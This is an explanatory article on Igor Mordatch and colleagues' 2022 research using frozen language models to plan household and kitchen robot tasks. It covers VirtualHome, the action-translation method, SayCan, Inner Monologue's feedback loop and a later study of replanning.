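# Igor Mordatch's work on language models as planners for embodied agents

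## Background: planning for an agent with a body, and how plans were tested

Igor Mordatch is a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote two papers on large language models as planners for embodied agents while at Google in 2022. An embodied agent is a robot or simulated character that acts on the objects around it. A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a passage continues from a very large body of text. That text includes many descriptions of how people cook, tidy up and get ready for bed. In both papers, Mordatch and his co-authors examined whether a planner could use this information without further training.

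In January 2022 Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, had a language model break tasks such as "make breakfast" into steps for a character in a simulated home. Six months later Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, used language models to plan for real robots as well, and told the model in words what had happened after each action. Wenlong Huang is the first author of both papers, sharing equal credit on the second with Fei Xia and Ted Xiao. Mordatch and Deepak Pathak, of Carnegie Mellon University, were equal advisers on the first. Mordatch is ninth of 17 authors on the second, so its conclusions are the team's and can't be taken as Mordatch's personal views.

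### The planner and the low-level policy

Roboticists often split the control of a robot into two parts. A planner chooses the sequence of steps, and a low-level policy turns each step into movement. Given the step "pick up the can", the policy computes where the gripper has to go and when to close it.

In Huang, Xia and colleagues' setup, the robot has a library Π of policies π<sub>k</sub>, each trained beforehand for one short behaviour and paired with a short verbal description, or label, ℓ<sub>k</sub>. A policy with its label is a skill. A person gives the robot an instruction i, and the planner has to find a sequence of skills that fulfils it. Because the planner only picks labels and doesn't move the robot's joints, a system that handles only text can do the job.

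The older name for the whole problem is task and motion planning. A robot has to solve the discrete problem of choosing its next action together with the continuous problem of finding a path for its arm. Researchers traditionally used optimisation or symbolic reasoning. In the symbolic approach, somebody writes down what must be true before each action and what becomes true after it, and a program searches for a chain of actions from the present state to the goal.

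Somebody has to supply all those facts, and a home involves a great many of them. People leave most of them out when they explain a task to each other. *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of watching television. One person might tell another to switch the set on and watch it from the sofa, but a robot would also need to know to pick up the remote control and sit down.

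Puig and colleagues set out to collect the missing steps. They asked crowd workers to name a household activity and describe it, which produced 1,814 descriptions. Workers then rebuilt the descriptions as programs, using a visual coding tool adapted from one for children, and a group of better-qualified workers checked the results. Extra programs for selected tasks brought the total to 2,821 programs. Descriptions averaged 3.2 sentences, and programs averaged 11.6 steps. Even so, when other workers rated a sample of 100 programs, they found only 64% complete. Another 28% lacked a minor step, and 8% lacked a crucial one, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

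Learning from these examples was also hard. Puig and colleagues trained a neural network to translate descriptions into programs. On a simplified set with only 12 kinds of action, the best version's programs overlapped well with the reference programs (0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1), but only 39.8% of them ran in the simulator. The network also needed a written account of how to do the task as input.

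### Prompting a frozen model

Using a pre-trained language model could make most of this collecting unnecessary. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues kept the model frozen, meaning that they didn't change its parameters, the numbers set by training. They influenced its output only through the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The prompt gave one example task and its steps as a list of short numbered actions, followed by the name of a new task. A large enough model tends to continue with a list in the same form for the new task.

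Researchers call this in-context learning. The example affects the output only while it is in the prompt, and it does not change the model. The term "zero-shot" in the paper's title can mislead, since the prompt contains an example. But that example is of a different task, and the model gets no training on household plans.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues to adjust a pre-trained model's parameters on data from the new task. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), Li, Puig and colleagues initialized a policy network with a language model and fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations to predict the next action directly. Mordatch was one of the paper's 14 authors. This approach needs demonstrations from the environment. A frozen planner needs far fewer, perhaps one per prompt, but it gets far less information about which actions the environment will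 accept.

### Mordatch's earlier work on sequences

Two papers from 2021 lead up to the planning work. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which Mordatch and Aravind Srinivas advised equally, treated control as sequence prediction. A transformer, the type of network behind the GPT language models, reads a record of past states, actions and the reward still to be earned, and predicts the next action. Setting this reward high prompts the network for the kind of action that went with high rewards in its training data.

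Mordatch was the last of four authors on *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021). The team froze the main layers of the language model GPT-2 and reused them on strings of bits, images and protein sequences. They trained only the small remaining parts, about 0.086% of the parameters in one image task, and reached accuracy comparable to that of fully trained transformers on seven tasks.

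The 2021 papers applied the methods of language models to other kinds of data, while the planners of 2022 used words to state the plan. These planners were only part of Mordatch's work that year. His page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Igor Mordatch*, lists 14 preprints from 2022, on subjects that include robotic assembly and reinforcement learning. Mordatch (2022) also gave an invited talk, *Language models and interactive decision-making*, at a workshop on human-in-the-loop learning held on 2 December at NeurIPS (2022), a major machine-learning conference.

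### VirtualHome

Testing a planner on everyday tasks requires a simulator that offers many different things to do, and most simulators of the time offered too few. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues chose VirtualHome, which Puig and colleagues had built alongside their collection of programs. The original 2018 version had six furnished homes, averaging 357 objects each, and animated only the 12 most common actions. By 2022 VirtualHome supported 42 atomic actions, such as "walk" and "open", which it treats as single units. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues ran their plans in seven household scenes.

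A plan in VirtualHome is a program with one step per line. Each step consists of a verb and the object or objects it applies to. This is the program that Puig and colleagues give for watching television:

```
[WALK]     <television> (1)
[SWITCHON] <television> (1)
[WALK]     <sofa> (1)
[SIT]      <sofa> (1)
[WATCH]    <television> (1)
```

The number identifies one particular object, so the character watches the same television it switched on. Language models are better at ordinary English than at this notation, so Huang, Abbeel and colleagues wrote a two-way mapping between the two for each action. The model works with phrases such as "walk to living room", which are converted to lines of code for the simulator. An admissible action is a step that the environment recognises and can carry out.

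The tasks came from the 2018 collection, whose 2,821 entries cover 292 distinct tasks. Each entry has a task name, a description in English and a program. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues chose 88 of the tasks at random for testing and kept the other 204 as a demonstration set. They took example plans for the prompt only from the demonstration set, and also used it to train the fine-tuned models they used for comparison. They left out the descriptions, so the planner had to work from the task name alone, which was harder than what Puig and colleagues had asked of their network.

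VirtualHome largely removes the low-level policy from the test. In the 2018 simulator, the character has full information about the scene and moves using animations defined by hand, so it does not fail at physical actions such as picking up milk or sitting on a sofa. This suits a study of planning because a failed plan suggests a fault in the planner, but success in VirtualHome is not evidence that a physical robot could carry out the same plan. *Inner Monologue* later addressed skills that fail partway through.

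### Three ways to score a plan

Executability is the share of plans that the simulator can parse and run without breaking a common-sense condition. To parse, a plan must have the right syntax and use only actions and objects that exist in the environment. "Microwave the chocolate milk" fails to parse because VirtualHome has neither that action nor that object. The conditions depend on the state of the home at each step. The character cannot take milk from a closed fridge, but once it opens the fridge, the simulator records the door as open for later steps. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues averaged executability over the 88 tasks and the seven scenes.

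Correctness is the share of judgments in which crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk decided that a plan would accomplish its task. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues also considered a cheaper automatic check, which would run the generated plan and a human plan and compare the state of the home at the end of each. But that check requires a fixed starting state for every task, which they thought unsuitable for tasks as loosely defined as these.

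A plan can do well on either measure and fail the other. For the task "drink milk", the plan "walk to kitchen, walk to bedroom, sit on bed" runs without error but never involves milk. Puig and colleagues point out that even an empty program always runs. In one of their tests, they picked stored programs at random, regardless of the task. All of them ran, but their average overlap with the right answer was 0.207.

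Most people would accept "walk to kitchen, grab milk, drink milk" as a way to drink milk. If the milk is in the fridge, the simulator stops at the second step because the plan doesn't include opening the door. Human judges fill this gap without noticing, using the same common sense that Puig and colleagues had paid people to write down. Plans can therefore score high on correctness, which shows that they make sense to a person, and still have very low executability. The first plans generated by language models had this problem.

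Human judgments cost money and time, so Huang, Abbeel and colleagues obtained them only for their main methods. For the rest of their analysis they compared each generated program p with a human-written program q for the same task:

score(p, q) = LCS(p, q) / max(|p|, |q|)

Here LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of steps that appear in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed. The bars stand for the number of steps in a program. The score runs from 0, for programs with no steps in common, to 1, for identical programs.

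The television program above makes a good test of the measure. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues print another program from the same collection, for the task "Relax on sofa", and it describes nearly the same evening:

| "Watch TV" | "Relax on sofa" | Match |
|---|---|---|
| | walk to living room | |
| walk to television | walk to television | yes |
| | find television | |
| switch on television | switch on television | yes |
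| walk to sofa | | |
| | find sofa | |
| sit on sofa | sit on sofa | yes |
| | turn to television | |
| watch television | watch television | yes |

Four steps match and the longer program has eight, so the score is 4/8 = 0.5. Both programs end with the character on the sofa in front of a working television. Differences that hardly matter, such as "find sofa" in one program and "walk to sofa" in the other, cut the score in half.

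Human programs for the same task differ at least as much. Among the 128 programs that Puig and colleagues collected for "watch TV", the average score between pairs was 0.40. It was 0.26 for "make coffee" and 0.04 for "clean", which can mean many things. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues compared different human programs for the same task and found a maximum score of 0.489. A generated plan that scores 0.45 may therefore be as close to the reference as another person's plan. When a task had several human programs, Huang's team counted the best match, but most tasks had only one, so a sensible plan that did the task differently lost points.

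The measure can also score a plan too high. If a plan leaves "open fridge" out of a ten-step program, it still scores 0.9, although it cannot run.

Puig and colleagues found that programs with higher scores generally got better human ratings. But they tested this on only 40 programs, all of which scored 0.5 or more. That is higher than any score Huang, Abbeel and colleagues found when comparing two people's programs for the same task. It is much less certain that the measure tracks quality at lower scores, where most plans written from a task name alone would fall. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues treated it only as a stand-in for human judgment.

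## Turning a language model's free-form plan into steps the agent can execute

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang and colleagues first tested the one-example prompt alone. The largest model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Ten crowd workers judged its plans, which scored 77.86% for correctness, against 70.05% for human-written plans for the same tasks. But only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans ran in the VirtualHome simulator.

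GPT-3's lead of about eight points is weak evidence that it planned better than people. The standard errors across the ten judges were 6.42 and 5.44 points, so the gap could easily be chance. People also had to write their plans with a visual tool that offered only VirtualHome's own actions, while GPT-3 could write anything. For "brush teeth", GPT-3's plan includes putting toothpaste on the brush and the brush in the mouth. VirtualHome has no "brush" action, and the human plan stops once the character has picked up the toothbrush.

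### Why the plans did not run

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why VirtualHome could not interpret the free-form plans:

- **Wrong format.** The simulator expects "walk to" and a place, so "I first walk to the bedroom" fails.
- **Unknown words.** "Microwave the chocolate milk" fails for this reason.
- **Ambiguous words.** People may say "open TV", but the action they want is "switch on TV".

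Smaller models appeared to do better. GPT-2 1.5B, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, had an executability of 39.40%, about five times GPT-3's. However, most of its executable plans repeated the example from the prompt, which could be executed but didn't address the new task. The judges accepted only 29.25% of GPT-2's plans, and even that figure may be too high, because they sometimes accepted plans that merely restated the task, such as "go to bed" for "go to sleep", against the questionnaire's instructions.

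Copying was less common in the large models but did occur. GPT-3's sample plan for the task "walk to room" consists of the seven steps of the "read book" example, ending with the character in a chair with a novel. Its plan for vacuuming also has the character sit down first.

Correctness did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-Neo, an openly available model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 65.29%, while a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 49.44%.

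### The algorithm

Huang and colleagues could have written rules to reword each bad step. Instead they used a second frozen model, Sentence-RoBERTa, as a translator. It converts a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together. For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

C(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is lower the further apart they point. The method uses it both to choose the example and to translate the steps:

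1. **Choose an example.** Compare the name of the new task with the names of the 204 demonstration tasks. Put the closest one in the prompt, together with its human-written plan. For "apply lotion", the closest was "shave".
2. **Sample candidates.** Have the planning model write k phrases for the next step. Huang and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 10.
3. **Compare.** Embed each phrase and measure its similarity to all 47,522 admissible actions, which cover every permitted combination of an action and its objects.
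4. **Score.** Give each pair of a phrase â and an admissible action a the score

   S(â, a) = C(f(â), f(a)) + β · P(â)

   where f produces the embedding, P(â) is the phrase's mean log probability and β sets how much that probability counts.
5. **Append.** Add the highest-scoring admissible action to the plan and to the prompt.
6. **Repeat or stop.** Stop when more than half of the sampled phrases are empty, when the best score is below a threshold ε, or when the plan reaches its maximum length.

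The mean log probability comes from the planning model. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each one a probability given the text before it. For a phrase of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ,

P(â) = (1/n) Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | earlier text)

This number is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more naturally the phrase continues the plan. Without this term, the method would choose whichever phrase most resembled an admissible action, even if it made little sense at that point.

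Step 5 puts the translated action in the prompt and discards the original phrase. If the model writes "take the milk out of the fridge" and the translator picks "grab milk", the model continues from "grab milk". Translating the whole plan at the end would be simpler, but later actions could then depend on something the translation had dropped.

A language model may plan for a different world from the simulator's. For "order pizza", it might have the agent find a restaurant's website and click through to the checkout. In VirtualHome, the nearest equivalent is to walk to a computer, switch it on and type on the keyboard. The prompt therefore uses a similar task as its example, to show the model how much detail the simulator can handle.

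Huang and colleagues ran only one plan per task in the simulator. They ruled out running several and keeping one that worked, because repeated attempts would give the planner information about the environment. The method is therefore open loop, meaning that it produces the complete plan before the character moves.

### One step with numbers

Suppose the task is "get glass of milk" and the character is standing in front of a closed fridge. The phrases and numbers below are invented, except for β = 0.3, which Huang and colleagues used.

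| Phrase from the planning model | Closest admissible action | Similarity | Mean log probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open the refrigerator door" | open fridge | 0.90 | −0.8 | 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66 |
| "take out the milk" | grab milk | 0.78 | −0.3 | 0.78 − 0.09 = 0.69 |

"Grab milk" has the higher score, although it is the less similar match. Its mean log probability of −0.3 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 74%, compared with about 45% for −0.8, and this gap outweighs the difference in similarity.

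Huang and colleagues tried thresholds (ε) of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With ε = 0.4 the plan continues, but with ε = 0.8 it ends here, since 0.69 is too low. A threshold of 0.8 is so strict that even a phrase that matches an admissible action perfectly, with a similarity of 1, fails if its mean log probability is below about −0.67.

In this example the highest-scoring action is also wrong, because the fridge is closed and the simulator would stop at "grab milk". The score doesn't depend on whether the door is open. The planning model may still put the steps in the right order, because people usually describe opening a fridge before taking something out, but the algorithm doesn't check the order.

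### Results with the models of 2022

Huang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 175B and to Codex 12B, an OpenAI model trained on code. The LCS score, given here as a percentage, measures overlap with a human-written program.

| Planner | Executability | LCS score | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B, prompt only | 18.07% | 16.97% | 64.87% |
| Codex 12B, full method | 78.57% | 24.72% | 54.88% |
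| GPT-3 175B, prompt only | 7.79% | 17.82% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 175B, full method | 73.05% | 24.09% | 66.13% |
| GPT-3 13B, prompt only | 25.87% | 13.40% | 49.44% |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned | 66.07% | 34.08% | 64.92% |
| Human-written plans | 100% | not applicable | 70.05% |

Executability rose more than fourfold for Codex and more than ninefold for GPT-3. Codex's plans averaged about seven steps both before and after, so its gain isn't explained by very short plans being easier to run. GPT-3's plans shortened from an average of 9.7 steps to 7.4.

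Correctness fell by about 10 points for Codex and 12 for GPT-3, though standard errors of about 5 to 8 points make the size of the drop uncertain. The choice of settings may have contributed to the drop, because Huang and colleagues reported the best run for each method based on executability and LCS score, not correctness. They also don't describe a separate set of tasks for tuning, so the figures for all the methods may be somewhat inflated.

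The fine-tuned model is the least favorable comparison for the frozen approach. Fine-tuning GPT-3 13B on the demonstration tasks raised its executability by 40 points and its correctness by 15, so both could improve together. The fine-tuned model was about as correct as the full method with GPT-3 175B, which has 13 times as many parameters, and its plans were closer to the human programs. However, its plans were less executable, and fine-tuning required access to the model's training, which the frozen method does not need.

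Huang and colleagues also removed each component in turn to see how much it contributed:

| Version | Executability, Codex 12B | Executability, GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.57% | 73.05% |
| Without translation into admissible actions | 31.49% | 36.04% |
| With a fixed example instead of a similar one | 50.86% | 60.82% |
| With translation only after the plan is complete | 55.19% | 40.10% |

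Translation mattered most for both models. But even without it, GPT-3's executability was 36.04% with a well-chosen example, compared with 7.79% with a fixed one. A well-chosen example apparently helps a lot by showing the model which phrases to use. LCS scores stayed between 22.5% and 25% in all of these tests.

The translator could be small. With GPT-3 as the planner, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters gave an executability of 77.60%, slightly better than the larger model in the main experiment. Replacing BERT with averaged GloVe vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed embedding, lowered executability to 47.40%.

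In another test, Huang and colleagues added a written description of how to do the task to the prompt. Codex's LCS score rose from 24.72% to 32.87%, so part of the original shortfall arose because the prompt hadn't specified which of several reasonable ways of doing the task the human author had chosen. Puig and colleagues had reported a similar score, 34%, for a network trained on such descriptions, though they probably divided the tasks differently.

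Executability and correctness are both averages, so neither gives the share of plans that pass both tests. To calculate that share, Huang and colleagues counted a plan as correct if at least 70% of the judges accepted it. Of the 88 human plans, 58 (65.91%) were both executable and correct. The share for GPT-3 with only a prompt could have been at most 7.79%, because only that percentage of its plans were executable. Huang and colleagues considered translation promising on this measure but reported that it still fell far short of the human figure.

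### Why correctness fell

The translator handled steps with more than one action badly, because no single admissible action means the same as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". Other plans stopped too early because VirtualHome lacked a necessary action, and no candidate was close enough to keep the score above the threshold. In GPT-3's translated plan for "wash teeth", the character only switches on the tap and picks up the toothbrush.

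The sample plans suggest that the retrieved example could also lead the model to a wrong plan. For "put on your shoes", the full method with GPT-3 produced "find shoes, turn to shoes, point at shoes, wash shoes". It produced the same sequence for "pick up toys" and "brush teeth", with a toy and a toothbrush in place of the shoes. For "hang pictures", the character hangs up some keys. All these steps are admissible, but a judge would be right to reject the plans.

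An admissible step can still fail when the character tries it. In the sample plan for "put away groceries", the character opens the fridge and puts food in it without first picking any up. Translation guarantees that VirtualHome recognises every step, so the remaining failures must have come from missing steps, steps in the wrong order or unavailable objects.

### What "zero-shot" and "planning" mean here

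The full method doesn't update the models' parameters, but it is further from zero-shot than using a single fixed example, because it picks the closest match from 204 tasks with human-written plans. Huang and colleagues describe this as weak supervision. The method also requires a complete list of admissible actions. That is practical for VirtualHome, but Huang and colleagues suggest that larger or continuous sets of actions would need sampling or some other way of finding a match.

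Huang and colleagues made their claim about planning more modest as the paper developed. An early abstract, still on their project page, describes the output as "low-level plans", but the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 calls it "mid-level plans". The new wording is more accurate because a step such as "grab cup" still leaves the movement to a low-level policy. Huang and colleagues expected that low-level control would probably require fine-tuning on data from the particular environment.

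### Giving the planner information about the room

The planner receives the task name and an example, but no description of the room. Huang and colleagues compare this with how the crowd workers wrote their programs by imagining a home. The method also assumes that a plan refers to only one object of each kind, so it can't handle a task such as stacking two plates beside a cup.

Mordatch's fine-tuning paper with Li and Puig, *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, appeared within weeks of the first paper and gives the network this information. At each step, the network receives the goal, the actions so far and a list of the names, states and positions of the objects in view, then outputs one action. After the character acts, the network receives an updated list, so it works in a closed loop.

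Li, Puig and colleagues used GPT-2 and 20,000 demonstrations in VirtualHome. A symbolic planner generated the demonstrations from the conditions and effects of every action, so people still had to supply knowledge that using a frozen language model was meant to make unnecessary. The goals were also narrower than "make breakfast", because they came from templates and specified the exact result, such as two apples inside the fridge.

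The main test used new combinations of familiar things. For example, plates and fridges both appeared in training goals, but putting a plate in the fridge appeared only in the test. Li and colleagues report a 43.6% improvement on such tasks over networks that did not start from a language model. When only the starting parameters differed, the same network completed 58.2% of the new tasks starting from GPT-2's parameters and 47.0% learning from scratch. On tasks like those in training, learning from scratch was slightly better, at 90.8% against 87.6%, so pre-training helped specifically with new combinations. When Li and colleagues froze GPT-2's parameters and trained only the rest of the network, it completed 17.0% of the new tasks.

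The benefit did not depend on the words' meaning. Li and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary, so that "put one fork on the table" became "brought wise character trees fine yet". After fine-tuning on all 20,000 demonstrations with the shuffled words, the network completed 58.8% of the new tasks, about the same as with ordinary English. Prompting GPT-3 for a plan, by contrast, relies on the model's knowledge of facts such as milk being kept in a fridge. The fine-tuned network still made grounding errors, such as putting cutlets in the fridge when the goal was salmon.

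The network could also learn without demonstrations. In another version, the character tried actions itself, and a hand-written program relabelled failed attempts with any goals they had achieved by accident. Trained on these attempts, the network completed 25.5% of new tasks, though this test is not directly comparable with the one above. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error from rewards, completed none of the tasks.

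A planner can also receive information about the room without any change to its parameters. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (Gramopadhye and Szafir, October 2022) extended Huang and colleagues' algorithm by matching each step to particular objects in the scene. With a version of GPT-2 as the planner, the share of steps that ran before a plan failed rose from 16.4% to 50.8%. These figures are not comparable with Huang and colleagues' scores, which are for whole plans.

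## Telling the planner what happened: Inner Monologue

An open-loop planner cannot react to anything that happens after the robot starts moving. If the gripper drops a can, the robot still drives over to hand it to someone. The plan also stays the same if one object hides another or the person changes the request halfway through.

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang and colleagues addressed this by writing a short report of what happened into the language model's prompt after each action. They built their kitchen robot on SayCan, an earlier Google system that they also used as the baseline.

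### SayCan, the baseline

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a robot a fixed list of skills and had a language model score them. SayCan computes how probable each skill's label is as the next line of the plan. It then multiplies this by the skill's value function, a learned estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. The robot runs the skill π with the highest product:

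p(ℓ<sub>π</sub> | i, earlier steps) × p(c<sub>π</sub> | s, ℓ<sub>π</sub>)

Here i is the instruction, ℓ<sub>π</sub> is the skill's label, s is the current state and c<sub>π</sub> means that the skill succeeds. The first factor estimates whether the skill is useful for the task, and the second whether the robot can do it now.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help, but the robot can't see a sponge. With invented numbers, "pick up the sponge" might have a language score of 0.5 and a value of 0.1, for a product of 0.05. "Find a sponge" might have a language score of 0.3 and a value of 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

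Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen, with Google's PaLM as the language model. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and completed 74%. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, SayCan planned only 67% correctly in the mock kitchen. A method close to Mordatch's first planner, which matched freely written steps to the nearest skill, planned 74% correctly. The gap between SayCan and this method was wider on the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it had already done part of the task. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, and the matching method 36%.

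After running a skill, SayCan adds the skill's label to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. The value functions respond to the new state, so they can rule out some impossible next steps. But the language model continues from a prompt that lists picking up the sponge as done, even if the sponge is on the floor. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that SayCan couldn't easily react when a skill failed despite a high value. In a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Karol Hausman, a co-author of both papers, called SayCan's plans "open loop" and "very myopic".

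### One pass through the loop

Huang and colleagues demonstrated their method on the request "put a coke in the top drawer", with people deliberately making some of the robot's actions fail. In simplified form, part of such a run goes like this:

1. **Instruction.** The prompt contains a few example tasks, followed by the request.
2. **Chosen skill.** The planner selects "pick up the coke", and the system adds this line to the prompt.
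3. **Execution.** The low-level policy moves the arm, but the gripper closes on nothing.
4. **Feedback.** A success detector classifies the attempt as a failure, and the system writes that result under the action.
5. **Next choice.** The planner selects "pick up the coke" again, because trying again is now a likely continuation of the text. After a report of success, it would move on to putting the can in the drawer.

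The whole history stays in the prompt. Fei Xia, another co-author of both papers, compared it on TalkRL to a scratch pad that every component can write on. The language model stays frozen, and a new source of feedback only has to output text, though the skills and some of the detectors still need their own training.

Huang and colleagues studied three types of feedback:

- **Success detection** reports whether the last action worked, as a yes or no.
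- **Passive scene description** arrives automatically in a fixed format. It may list the objects in view or the parts of the task that the robot has completed.
- **Active scene description** consists of answers to questions that the planner asks. A person or a visual question-answering model can supply them, and a person's answer can also express a preference, such as which of two drinks to bring.

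The planner decides when to ask a question by comparing the scores for continuing and asking. According to Xia, examples in the prompt show when a request is ambiguous enough to need a question. If asking scores higher, the language model writes a free-form question. The main success rates below cover only the first two types of feedback.

The three test systems combined different components. The tabletop tests used OpenAI's InstructGPT with pick-and-place skills, while the kitchen robot used PaLM with SayCan's larger library of skills. The effect of feedback is therefore easier to judge by comparing results within a system than across systems.

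### What the experiments found

The first test used a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. Huang and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task and compared three versions of their planner. All three received a list of objects. One also received success reports, and another received a description of progress. In the progress version, the model first inferred the sub-tasks, then wrote out what remained after each step. This extra written reasoning may explain part of the progress version's advantage.

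The progress version did best on most tasks. For "put the blocks in their matching bowls", success rose from 56% with the object list alone to 70% with success reports and 82% with progress descriptions. CLIPort, a policy trained on demonstrations of whole tasks, scored 0% because it hadn't been trained on this one. The language model could work out which bowl each block belonged in and call the pick-and-place skill for one block at a time.

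CLIPort outperformed Inner Monologue on some of the tasks it was trained on. CLIPort cannot detect when a task is finished, so Huang and colleagues also tested it with a perfect signal that stopped it at the right time. With that signal, it put all the blocks into a named bowl in 94% of episodes, against 56% for the best version of Inner Monologue. The signal favored CLIPort, which could keep trying until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Even so, a separate planner had no clear advantage on a task with plenty of demonstrations.

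The second test used a real arm and two tasks, stacking blocks and sorting fruit and bottles onto different plates, with ten runs of each. The team deliberately disturbed the arm's movements, and objects could block the camera's view of each other. Across both tasks, the arm succeeded in 20% of runs without continuing feedback, 45% with updated object lists, 40% with success reports and 90% with both. The two kinds of feedback complement each other because a success report shows that a grasp failed, and an object list shows what is left to move. But with only 20 runs per version, the size of the gain is uncertain, and it also depends on how badly the team disturbed the arm.

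In the real kitchen, the robot had to drive around, handle objects and use drawers. Over 120 evaluations, with and without deliberate disturbances, the total rose from 30.8% for SayCan to 60.4% with both kinds of feedback. These are the totals and the rows in which people interfered:

| Kitchen tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With object and success reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
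| Mobile manipulation, disturbed | 0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All tasks, disturbed or not | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Without disturbances, SayCan completed at least half of the tasks in every category. With disturbances, it failed almost completely, as expected from its design, because the prompt never records that a skill has failed. The results for individual categories are rough estimates, since 120 evaluations spread over three systems and six categories come to about seven per figure. SayCan's total of 30.8% isn't comparable to the 74% in its own paper, which used other tasks and no such disturbances.

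### Where the feedback came from, and what it could not fix

People wrote the object descriptions in the kitchen, and scripts with access to the true state wrote them in the simulator. The experiments measured how well a language model uses feedback when much of it is accurate, and left the separate problem of perception partly unsolved. ViLD, an automatic detector that can look for objects by name, missed 28% of the objects in the team's check. If a can is missing from the description, the planner may mark the task finished while the can is still on the table.

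Huang and colleagues found that even when the feedback was accurate, the planner sometimes ignored it or chose a skill for an object that wasn't there. The planner generates each step by continuing the text in its prompt, which includes the feedback, and no rule forces the continuation to agree with that feedback.

Weak skills also limit performance. If a skill works with probability p and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A grasp that works 30% of the time succeeds within three attempts about 66% of the time, but retries don't help a grasp that never works. In SayCan's drawer tests, Ahn and colleagues found that the plans for all 21 requests were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them because errors built up along the chain of movements. On TalkRL, Hausman described the low-level skills as the bottleneck for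 the entire system.

A report of failure also doesn't identify the cause. Xia distinguished an unlucky movement, which is best retried, from a plan that can't work and has to be replaced. A yes-or-no detector gives the same output in both cases. In one demonstration, the robot had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, but Huang and colleagues had made the purple block too heavy to lift. After a person gave the hint that the purple block was too heavy, the planner proposed to "find a lighter block" and completed the task.

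In other demonstrations, a person changed the goal during a task and later told the robot to finish the previous one. The planner switched correctly both times. It also ended the task when told "please stop" and followed a new instruction in Chinese, although the prompt contained no examples of either. These behaviours are evidence of what the method made possible, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how often they worked, and reported that some, such as following instructions written in emojis, worked only occasionally.

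### Whether newer models still need the loop

A better model might make fewer mistakes and so need to replan less. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Using Vision Language Models as Closed-Loop Symbolic Planners for Robotic Applications* with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which take images as well as text. A simulated arm had to pack or sort objects in four environments while obeying rules about their order, such as placing the lemon before the soup can. Each combination of model, environment and planning method had 50 starting states, though the results leave out runs in which the motion planner failed.

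One chance to replan raised the share of runs in which every object ended up in the right place in all 12 combinations of model and environment. The average increase was 21.7 percentage points, and seven of the increases were statistically significant. Only the robot changed anything in these environments. The gain came largely from correcting the model's own poor placements, so replanning can help even when nobody interferes.

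Replanning did much less for the rules about order. With one chance to replan, the share of plans that obeyed them rose in one combination and fell in three, and none of these changes was significant. Wang and colleagues put this down mainly to the single opportunity for correction. They then varied how often the model replanned and whether the prompt included its previous plan, marked with which actions had worked. In the environment where the robot sorts fruit from other objects, the share of runs that met both the goal and the rules was:

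| Model | No replanning | One chance to replan | Most frequent replanning, with old plan | Most frequent replanning, without old plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3% | 8.9% | 17.9% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 64.6% | 89.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 0% |

One chance to replan raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of correct final positions from 68.8% to 95.6%, but the model broke the rules so often that its completion rate barely changed.

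Across all the environments, the most frequent replanning gave the best completion rate in 10 of 12 combinations, but only two of those results were significant. Replanning could also lower the completion rate, since a new plan can introduce errors as well as correct them. When packing boxes, Llama completed 71.4% of runs with no replanning and 30.6% with the most frequent replanning.

Including the old plan mattered more. It raised completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, 13 of them significantly, and the average gain in those 21 was 28.2 points. But models tended to stick to the old plan and so corrected fewer of its ordering mistakes. Because the old plan came with a record of which actions had succeeded, the experiment can't separate the benefit of remembering the plan from the benefit of success reports. Inner Monologue's prompt already included both the plan and the success reports.

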